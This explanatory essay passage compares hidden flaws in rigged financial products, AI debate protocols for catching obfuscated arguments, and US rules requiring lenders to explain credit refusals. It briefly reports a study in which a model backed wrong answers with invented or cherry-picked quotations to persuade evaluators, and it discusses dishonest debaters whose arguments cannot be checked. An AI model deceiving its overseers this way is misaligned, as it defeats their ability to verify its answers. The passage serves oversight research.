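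In this small example the buyer doesn't need to try them all. Comparing products in pairs would expose the bank, because two ordinary products have about four classes in common and two rigged ones have about 27. But if the bank could spread the lemons over a million classes, two products with 100 lemons each would share a lemon class only about 1% of the time. Arora and colleagues also worked out when several more sophisticated search methods fail. They then assumed that in those cases no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a rigged set of products from a random one.

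A buyer with unlimited computing power could search every combination and rule out tampering, because a random drawing almost certainly has no part this crowded. Real buyers can't do that search, even if the bank publishes the contents of every product. However, the mathematics describes what happens as the numbers grow, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to compare with the sizes of real products. The paper shows that undetectable rigging is possible in principle, but gives no evidence that any bank has done it.

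Buyers may be able to find the lemons once they know which loans defaulted. In the example, all ten loans in every lemon class default, which would happen by chance in only about 39 of the 39,600 good classes. Finding the lemons is harder when the default rates overlap. If good classes have default rates anywhere from 20% to 80%, and lemon classes from 50% to 80%, half of the good classes look just like lemons. Arora and colleagues could not prove from their main assumption that the rigging would stay hidden in this case. They did prove, for a slightly different way of constructing the products, that knowing which loans defaulted doesn't make a hard search easy.

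### What the honest seller loses

An honest bank that placed its loans at random has no obvious way to prove that it did. A bank can easily show that a drawing contains a dense part by pointing to it, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a drawing contains none. This is related to whether NP equals coNP.

Buyers who can't tell honest complexity from hidden flaws have to assume a product is flawed. The magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* illustrates the consequences with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. If a working car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is worthless, buyers will pay $800 for a car picked at random. Owners who know their cars work won't sell at that price, so only worthless cars remain and the market collapses.

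Arora and colleagues calculate the loss for a bank with an average number of lemons that wants cash and values its loans at 90% of what buyers would pay if they had the same information. The losses are percentages of what the whole portfolio would be worth without lemons:

| What the bank sells | Loss |
|---|---|
| Loans without pooling | 6.2% |
| Products that buyers can fully check | 2.3% |
| Products that buyers can't check | 8.5% |
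| Nothing | 9.0% |

The percentages depend on illustrative assumptions, but they show that pooling helps the honest bank only if buyers can check the products. If buyers can't, the bank would do better selling the loans separately, and pooling them is only slightly better than selling nothing.

A contract could impose a large fine on the bank if anyone ever finds a dense part in the drawing. This would deter cheats, but real banks must meet other constraints when they assemble products, so an honest bank may create a dense part without knowing it. A buyer who found it, by luck or by spending heavily on computing, could collect the fine. Having a trusted authority supply the random choices runs into the same constraints.

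Arora and colleagues prefer to change the product. A bank needs relatively few lemons to rig a payout that depends on the number of defaults. They propose payouts based on other formulas, which a bank could rig only by using so many lemons that known algorithms would find them. An honest bank would then lose less from buyers' suspicion, though it would have to sell a more exotic product. They left the details to a later paper.

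### Is the rigging still hard to find?

Several assumptions about which problems are hard were refuted in 2026, so the bank's assumption needs rechecking. In 2017, researchers showed that finding dense subgraphs is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. *Approximating Independent Sets Using Additive Combinatorics* (2026) cites their result, which lost its support when the hypothesis was refuted in October. But the 2017 result was about the hardest possible graphs, while the bank needs the search to be hard in random graphs with something planted in them. The algorithms that refuted the hypothesis are also much slower than polynomial time, so they don't give buyers a practical way to search.

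Specialists still treat the problem as hard. Chlamtáč (2026), in *An n^(0.3+ε)-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest*, uses a closely related conjecture about dense subgraphs as evidence that no one can improve an algorithm much further. A clique is the densest possible subgraph because a line connects every pair of points. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, wrote in November that no known polynomial-time algorithm reliably detects a planted clique much smaller than the square root of the number of points. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) notes that finding a planted dense subgraph is at least as hard for some ranges of size and density.

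One piece of evidence for the assumption now carries less weight, however. Researchers often test such problems against low-degree polynomials, a broad family of simple statistical tests. Ghosal and colleagues report that a similar assumption, with smaller planted subgraphs than Arora and colleagues use, withstands these tests. But *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) disproves a general conjecture that if problems of this kind withstand the tests, they are hard for every fast algorithm. The paper constructs random graphs with a hidden pattern that the tests miss completely but a simple calculation reveals almost at once. The assumption behind the financial example still stands, but there is less reason to be confident in it than there was in 2012.

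### Tests for hidden flaws

A test can separate honest complexity from hidden flaws only if honest answers pass it more often than flawed ones. Suppose a checker has 100 long answers, 80 of them correct, and a test rejects 18 of the 20 wrong answers and half of the correct ones. Of the accepted answers, 95% are correct, up from 80% before the test. But 40 of the 58 rejected answers are also correct, so treating rejection as proof of dishonesty would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

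This table shows how four proposed tests should work on the tangled program, the rigged products and an honest answer with no short justification. The entries come from reasoning about the tests, not from experiments.

| Test | Tangled, wrong program | Rigged products | Honest answer with no short justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a simpler version | Should help to expose the bug | No help | Fails |
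| Demand redundant evidence | Works if the evidence comes from someone else | No help | Fails if every step is necessary |
| Compare independent answers | Works if others solve the problem correctly | No help, as no other buyer can find the lemons either | Passes only if others can solve the problem |
| Set related problems with known answers | Works if they go beyond easy cases | Honest and dishonest sellers both fail | Passes only if the author has a general method |

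### Asking for a simpler version

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study might have done better if they could have sent the tangled program back to be rewritten with one function for each job. Rewriting a working program this way would take an hour or so, and if the program was broken, the rewrite would have to make the bug visible. The checker must still judge the new version on its own merits, because rewriting can remove an old bug or add a new one.

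The request does little against obfuscated arguments, because these can already be simple. For example, no rewording of the dishonest debater's two claims about the factors of RSA-2048 would show which one is false.

An honest author fails the test if no simpler version exists, and may fail if finding one takes time. Alpöge could not have supplied a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day he announced the result, and his colleagues published one five days later. A checker with a strict deadline would have rejected a correct proof. Developers who reward models for passing this test might also teach them to prefer questions with simple answers or to leave out complications.

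### Demanding redundant evidence

Separate lines of evidence protect against a single mistake, which is why the newer debate rules reject fragile arguments. But an author who chooses all the evidence can make it look more independent than it is. Wen and colleagues' model supported wrong answers with several invented or selectively chosen quotations, and a reader with limited time may find three quotations more persuasive than one. Similarly, the bank could offer any number of its products for inspection, and each would look normal by itself.

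The evidence is stronger if the checker chooses its source. For a program, a second person could write the tests without seeing the code. An honest author with a correct but fragile answer, such as the schedule with 200 requirements, still has no evidence to offer.

### Comparing independent answers

If several systems reach the same answer separately, a trick in one system's argument can't explain the agreement, but a shared mistake can. In Sedoc and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all eight attempts. Models trained on the same human ratings may also learn to make the same convincing errors.

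Comparing systems' answers with each other puts the most accurate system at the greatest disadvantage. Suppose one strong system is right 90% of the time on difficult yes-or-no questions, four weaker ones are right 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among the five is right only 32% of the time. The strong system's correct answers would usually disagree with the majority and so look like mistakes.

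Another option is to give a second system more time and see whether the answer changes. A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests this for questions that ask for the best of something, such as the cheapest delivery route. An author who stops early and claims to have found the best route can lose to an opponent who keeps searching and finds a better one. An honest author who stops early will also lose, unless they warned that a better route might exist. The method is much less useful for factoring, because an opponent can search for years and have nothing to show until they find a factor.

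### Questions with a secret answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also develops Brown-Cohen and Irving's idea of a trapdoor challenge, which tests whether an author can really answer the kind of question an argument relies on:

1. Alice writes out her argument.
2. Bob either disputes one of its steps or makes up a similar question whose answer he secretly knows. He puts the new question to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate.
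3. If the copy can't answer, Bob may continue the debate on his own question, where knowing the answer gives him the advantage. If it answers, he has to dispute a step in the original argument.

The challenge works for factoring. Suppose Alice divides the numbers below a large number x into 1,000 ranges and claims to know that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob multiplies 5,683 by 7,019, gives the copy the result, 39,888,977, and asks it the same question about that number. If the copy claims that there are no factors, Bob reveals 5,683. If it admits that it doesn't know, Alice's confidence about x looks like a bluff. (A real challenge would use primes with hundreds of digits, since a computer can factor this number instantly.)

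Bob's question has to look like the ones that come up in the debate. If he chose his primes in an unusual way, the copy might notice and answer "I don't know" about his number, while Alice went on bluffing about x. He also has to create the question together with its answer, which isn't always possible.

A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any text into a fixed-length string of zeros and ones, shows the difference. Suppose the task is to find a text w that, combined with a given text x, hashes to 256 zeros. Bob can't make up an example with a known solution, because finding one by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If the task instead allows any target string, he can choose x and w, calculate their hash, and ask Alice to find a text that produces the same hash when combined with x. Bob can easily set this second task, though it is just as hard for Alice as the first.

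A reader of the post objected that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know", and that this might be honest. Someone who created x by multiplying two primes knows its factors but doesn't know how to factor Bob's number. The reply in the comments was that repeated failures would count against Alice only if Bob's questions were about as hard as hers, and that nobody knew how to define such similarity usefully. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's 2025 rules avoid the problem by making Bob give probabilities instead.

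The honest bank has the same problem as the person who created x. A buyer could assemble a set of products at random, plant lemons in some of them, and challenge the bank to find the rigged ones. The bank would fail even if its own products were completely random. It knows they are random because it made them that way, which doesn't help it judge anyone else's products. The challenge would be a fairer test of an auditor who claims to have searched the bank's products and found no lemons, since an auditor who can't find the buyer's lemons has no basis for that claim.

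Brown-Cohen and Irving also consider a general method for Bob to choose questions. He picks a problem and a possible solution at random, and if the solution doesn't work, he asks the opposite question, which that solution does answer. Suppose the problem is to find a route of at most 100 kilometres between two towns. Bob draws a route at random. If it is 80 kilometres long, he asks for a route within the limit, and if it is 300, he asks for one that exceeds the limit without passing through any town twice. A computer can quickly find the shortest route on a large map, but no fast method is known for finding very long ones. An honest Alice who plans short routes perfectly could therefore fail the second question, even though she never claimed she could answer it.

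## Lenders who must give reasons for refusing credit

A credit scoring model may have an excellent record of predicting who will repay, but a US lender can't cite that record as its reason for refusing someone. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. The law therefore requires legibility, and researchers have measured what might be lost by meeting that requirement.

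### What the applicant must be told

A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to send its decision. Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that a refusal must either include the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or scored too few points, but it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but official commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

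The reasons must also be accurate. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and a steady income, because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. "Insufficient income" would be inaccurate, since the applicant currently earned enough. The journal suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead. This accuracy requirement is stricter than Kim and Lee's test for their translator, which only had to match the solver's answer.

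### From a score to a list of reasons

A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule, lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. In this invented example the pass mark is 160:

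| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit used | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Payment history | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 20 | none |
| Total | 120 | 165 | |

The lender would report the first three factors, in that order. Another accepted method, comparing the applicant with everyone who applied, could change the order.

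Reasons are harder to extract when factors matter only in combination. Suppose a missed payment raises an applicant's predicted risk by 8 percentage points, and a nearly full credit card together with a short credit history raises it by another 12, though neither matters alone. SHAP, a popular tool for explaining models, divides a joint effect among the factors involved, so the card and the short history get 6 points each and the missed payment tops the list. But paying down the card would lower the risk by 12 points, while undoing the missed payment would lower it by only 8. The list is therefore a misleading guide to what the applicant should change, even though it divides up the risk correctly.

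### The rule in late 2026

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, two of which concerned the notices lenders send when they refuse credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. According to Sumability's *CFPB Issues New Guidance Requiring AI Credit Decision Explainability*, the bureau had also told them to identify the behaviour that counted against the applicant, rather than give a vague entry such as "purchasing history". The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that, in its withdrawal notice, the bureau did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

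The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which affects the duty to give reasons. Lenders must therefore still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, but they have less official advice on how to produce them from a machine learning model.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

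A government could go further and ban scoring models that are too complex to understand. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out when such a ban would be wasteful. The paper assumes that a lender wants the most accurate prediction, f, while a regulator would prefer a somewhat different one, g, perhaps because it cares about fairness or about losses in a recession. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model, so it sees only a summary, the linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables, x. It can dictate the coefficients in that summary, but the lender decides everything the summary leaves out.

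The alternative is to allow only models that consist entirely of such a regression, which the regulator can then control completely. If both policies use the same variables, allowing complex models is better for the regulator whenever

min E[(f − g − βx)²] < min E[(g − βx)²],

where E is the average over applicants and each side uses the coefficients β that make it smallest. The left side is the disagreement that remains after the regulator has corrected everything it can see. The right side is the accuracy lost by squeezing the regulator's own ideal model into a few variables. A ban is therefore wasteful unless the two parties' disagreement is harder to summarise than good credit scoring is.

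The choice of variables also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a home-equity credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. The lender counts its average effect, while the regulator wants it to count only against the applicant. A summary based on past defaults may describe the model well overall, but it gives the regulator no control over how the model treats home-equity lines. A targeted summary would report that treatment.

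Blattner and colleagues tested these policies on the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, to predict default within 24 months from 518 variables. The simple model was a linear regression on five. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying, and the regulator wanted similar scores for minority and other applicants:

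| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |

Giving everyone the same prediction would produce an error of about 0.130. The simple model loses 46% of the complex model's improvement over that baseline, and the targeted summary loses 27% while almost eliminating the gap. Even the simple model the regulator would choose leaves a gap of 1 point, with a larger error of 0.1142.

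### Five variables or all 518

The five-variable model is a weak baseline, however. In the same paper, a commercial credit score used alone had a lower error, 0.1031, and logistic regression on all 518 variables had a much lower one, 0.0955. The logistic regression's AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who repaid as safer than a random person who defaulted, was 0.863, compared with 0.867 for the boosted trees.

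So only about an eighth of the simple model's extra error comes from using logistic regression instead of boosted trees. The rest comes from discarding 513 variables. This matters for the US rule because logistic regression adds up a contribution from each factor, so a lender can find an applicant's largest shortfalls even if the whole formula is too long for anyone to keep in mind. On these data, requiring lenders to explain each refusal would reduce accuracy very little, but banning models too large to grasp would reduce it a lot.

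A model that adds up its factors can still produce absurd reasons. In one of the paper's regressions, a marker for a missing card balance has a coefficient of 9.50 and a marker for a missing credit limit has one of −9.49. The two markers nearly always occur together and cancel out, but a lender who simply reported the largest factor would tell applicants that the missing balance was by far the main reason for the refusal. The lender has to merge or remove such duplicates before giving reasons.

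### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. The claim is strongest for structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns, where simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally once the data is well prepared. Rudin adds that removing parts of a complex model can create an artificial trade-off, and cutting 518 variables to five fits that description.

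Interpretability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. When data is limited, many different models are often about equally accurate, and the larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for any particular problem, and finding one can take a lot of computing.

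Rudin also objects to explanations fitted to an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one applicant in ten, no applicant knows whether it is wrong for them. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while using the wrong factors. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record may be easy to imitate using race, which is correlated with both in the data Rudin discusses. A defendant would then be told that the prediction was based on race, even though the model didn't use it.

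Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, raise the related problem that a lender may cite "too many accounts open" when the same model approved someone else with just as many. This objection is weaker because it also applies to an honest scorecard, where the other person may have scored enough points on other factors.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. The ban would impose no legibility tax, since it would apply only where interpretability doesn't reduce performance, but someone would have to build the interpretable model to find out whether the ban applied.

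### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, invited researchers to build an explainable model from about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines. The model had to predict from 23 variables whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry that won a recognition award. It divides the variables into ten groups, adds up points within each to get a risk estimate, and combines the ten estimates. The team also required that certain changes, such as a longer credit history, never raise the predicted risk.

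They compared this model with others on data they hadn't used for training. "Prepared" means that they had first divided each variable into ranges:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Their interpretable model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), prepared data | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression, prepared data | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), original data | 70.9% | 0.782 |
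| Logistic regression, original data | 69.9% | 0.771 |

The interpretable model scored 0.6 points higher than boosted trees on the same prepared data, but results varied by about 2 points between rounds of testing, so the two are best treated as tied. Preparing the data made more difference than the choice of model. Rudin, a co-author of the comparison, has warned that researchers tend to tune rival methods less carefully than their own, and that caution applies here too.

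For one applicant with a predicted default risk of 95.2%, the two groups of factors that contributed most to the model's prediction were late payments and a short credit history. The researchers took the two main factors from each group to get four reasons. The last two were that the average age of the person's accounts was 48 months or less and that it was 69 months or less. The first of these implies the second, so the applicant would have learned only three things.

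*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes another, much simpler entry, a model with just two rules of three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, while the best models reached about 74%. The gap in accuracy understates the loss, because a yes-or-no model can't rank the people it approves, and lenders may need a ranking to set terms. Chen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.621 for the same method, but this may exaggerate the loss. About half of these borrowers defaulted, so a yes-or-no model that is right 71% of the time should have an AUC of about 0.71.

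FICO's judging tested legibility. Data scientists saw each entry's explanations but not its predictions, and tried to work out what the model had predicted. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%.

The challenge data may also have favoured simple models. One of the 23 variables is itself an estimate of the applicant's risk, so part of the modelling was done before the contest began. Boosted trees had a small advantage in the much larger credit card data, which suggests that complex models can still find patterns that simple ones miss.

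### Which applicants lose

In a second test, Blattner and colleagues assumed the regulator had a different concern, losses in a recession. In normal times, limiting the lender to five variables raised the share refused among people who repaid from 10.3% to 11.8%, and the share approved among those who defaulted from 53.4% to 63.2%. The people who lose are presumably reliable borrowers whose favorable information is in the discarded variables. These figures are partly artificial, because the researchers added people whom lenders had recently rejected and assumed that all of them would repay in normal times.

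In the first test, the approval gap between minority applicants and others narrowed under the simple model. A narrower gap could mean that lenders approved more minority applicants or fewer of the others.

Lenders can meet the duty to give reasons even with some kinds of complex model. Rudin describes a model with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse an applicant. One such rule refuses anyone who has both a recent late payment and a high share of accounts with late payments. The whole model might fill several pages, but one rule fully explains each refusal.

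Refusals with many small causes are harder to explain. Suppose an applicant loses 2 points on each of 20 factors and misses the pass mark by 10. Four reasons account for only 8 points, so someone who fixed all four would still fail. The lender may still refuse the application, because the law requires it to state its reasons but doesn't require that the applicant be able to confirm them. The lender can therefore make a correct but complicated refusal, but the applicant gets a poor explanation of it.

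### What the reasons are good for

Applicants can use a lender's reasons to decide where to look for mistakes. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* (2026) explains that someone refused because of a credit report can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute errors in it. Mistakes become more likely as a model uses more information. Rudin considers a criminal risk score with over 130 inputs and supposes that clerks mistype 1% of them. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one. If a lender used that many inputs but gave only four reasons, those reasons wouldn't help an applicant find a mistake in the other inputs.

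From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). An applicant can spot a wrong income figure in that data even if the model's calculation has no short explanation.

Individual reasons are much less useful for finding discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant who reads "employment history" in a letter can't tell whether that has happened, because finding out requires comparing many applicants. Blattner and colleagues' targeted summary makes that comparison by selecting the variables that best predict whether someone belongs to a minority, such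 as average credit card limit.

The amended Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms a protected group more than others, whatever the lender intended, so federal law now gives regulators less reason to look for it. Under the new commentary, quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a neutral factor breaks the rule only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group. Opponents are challenging the change in court, and Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit.

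None of these studies counts how many mistaken refusals the notices have helped to reverse, so the benefit can't yet be compared with the small loss of accuracy. Public data on the reasons for refusals would help, but Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* notes that in 2026 the bureau dropped denial reasons from the information lenders must report about small-business loans.
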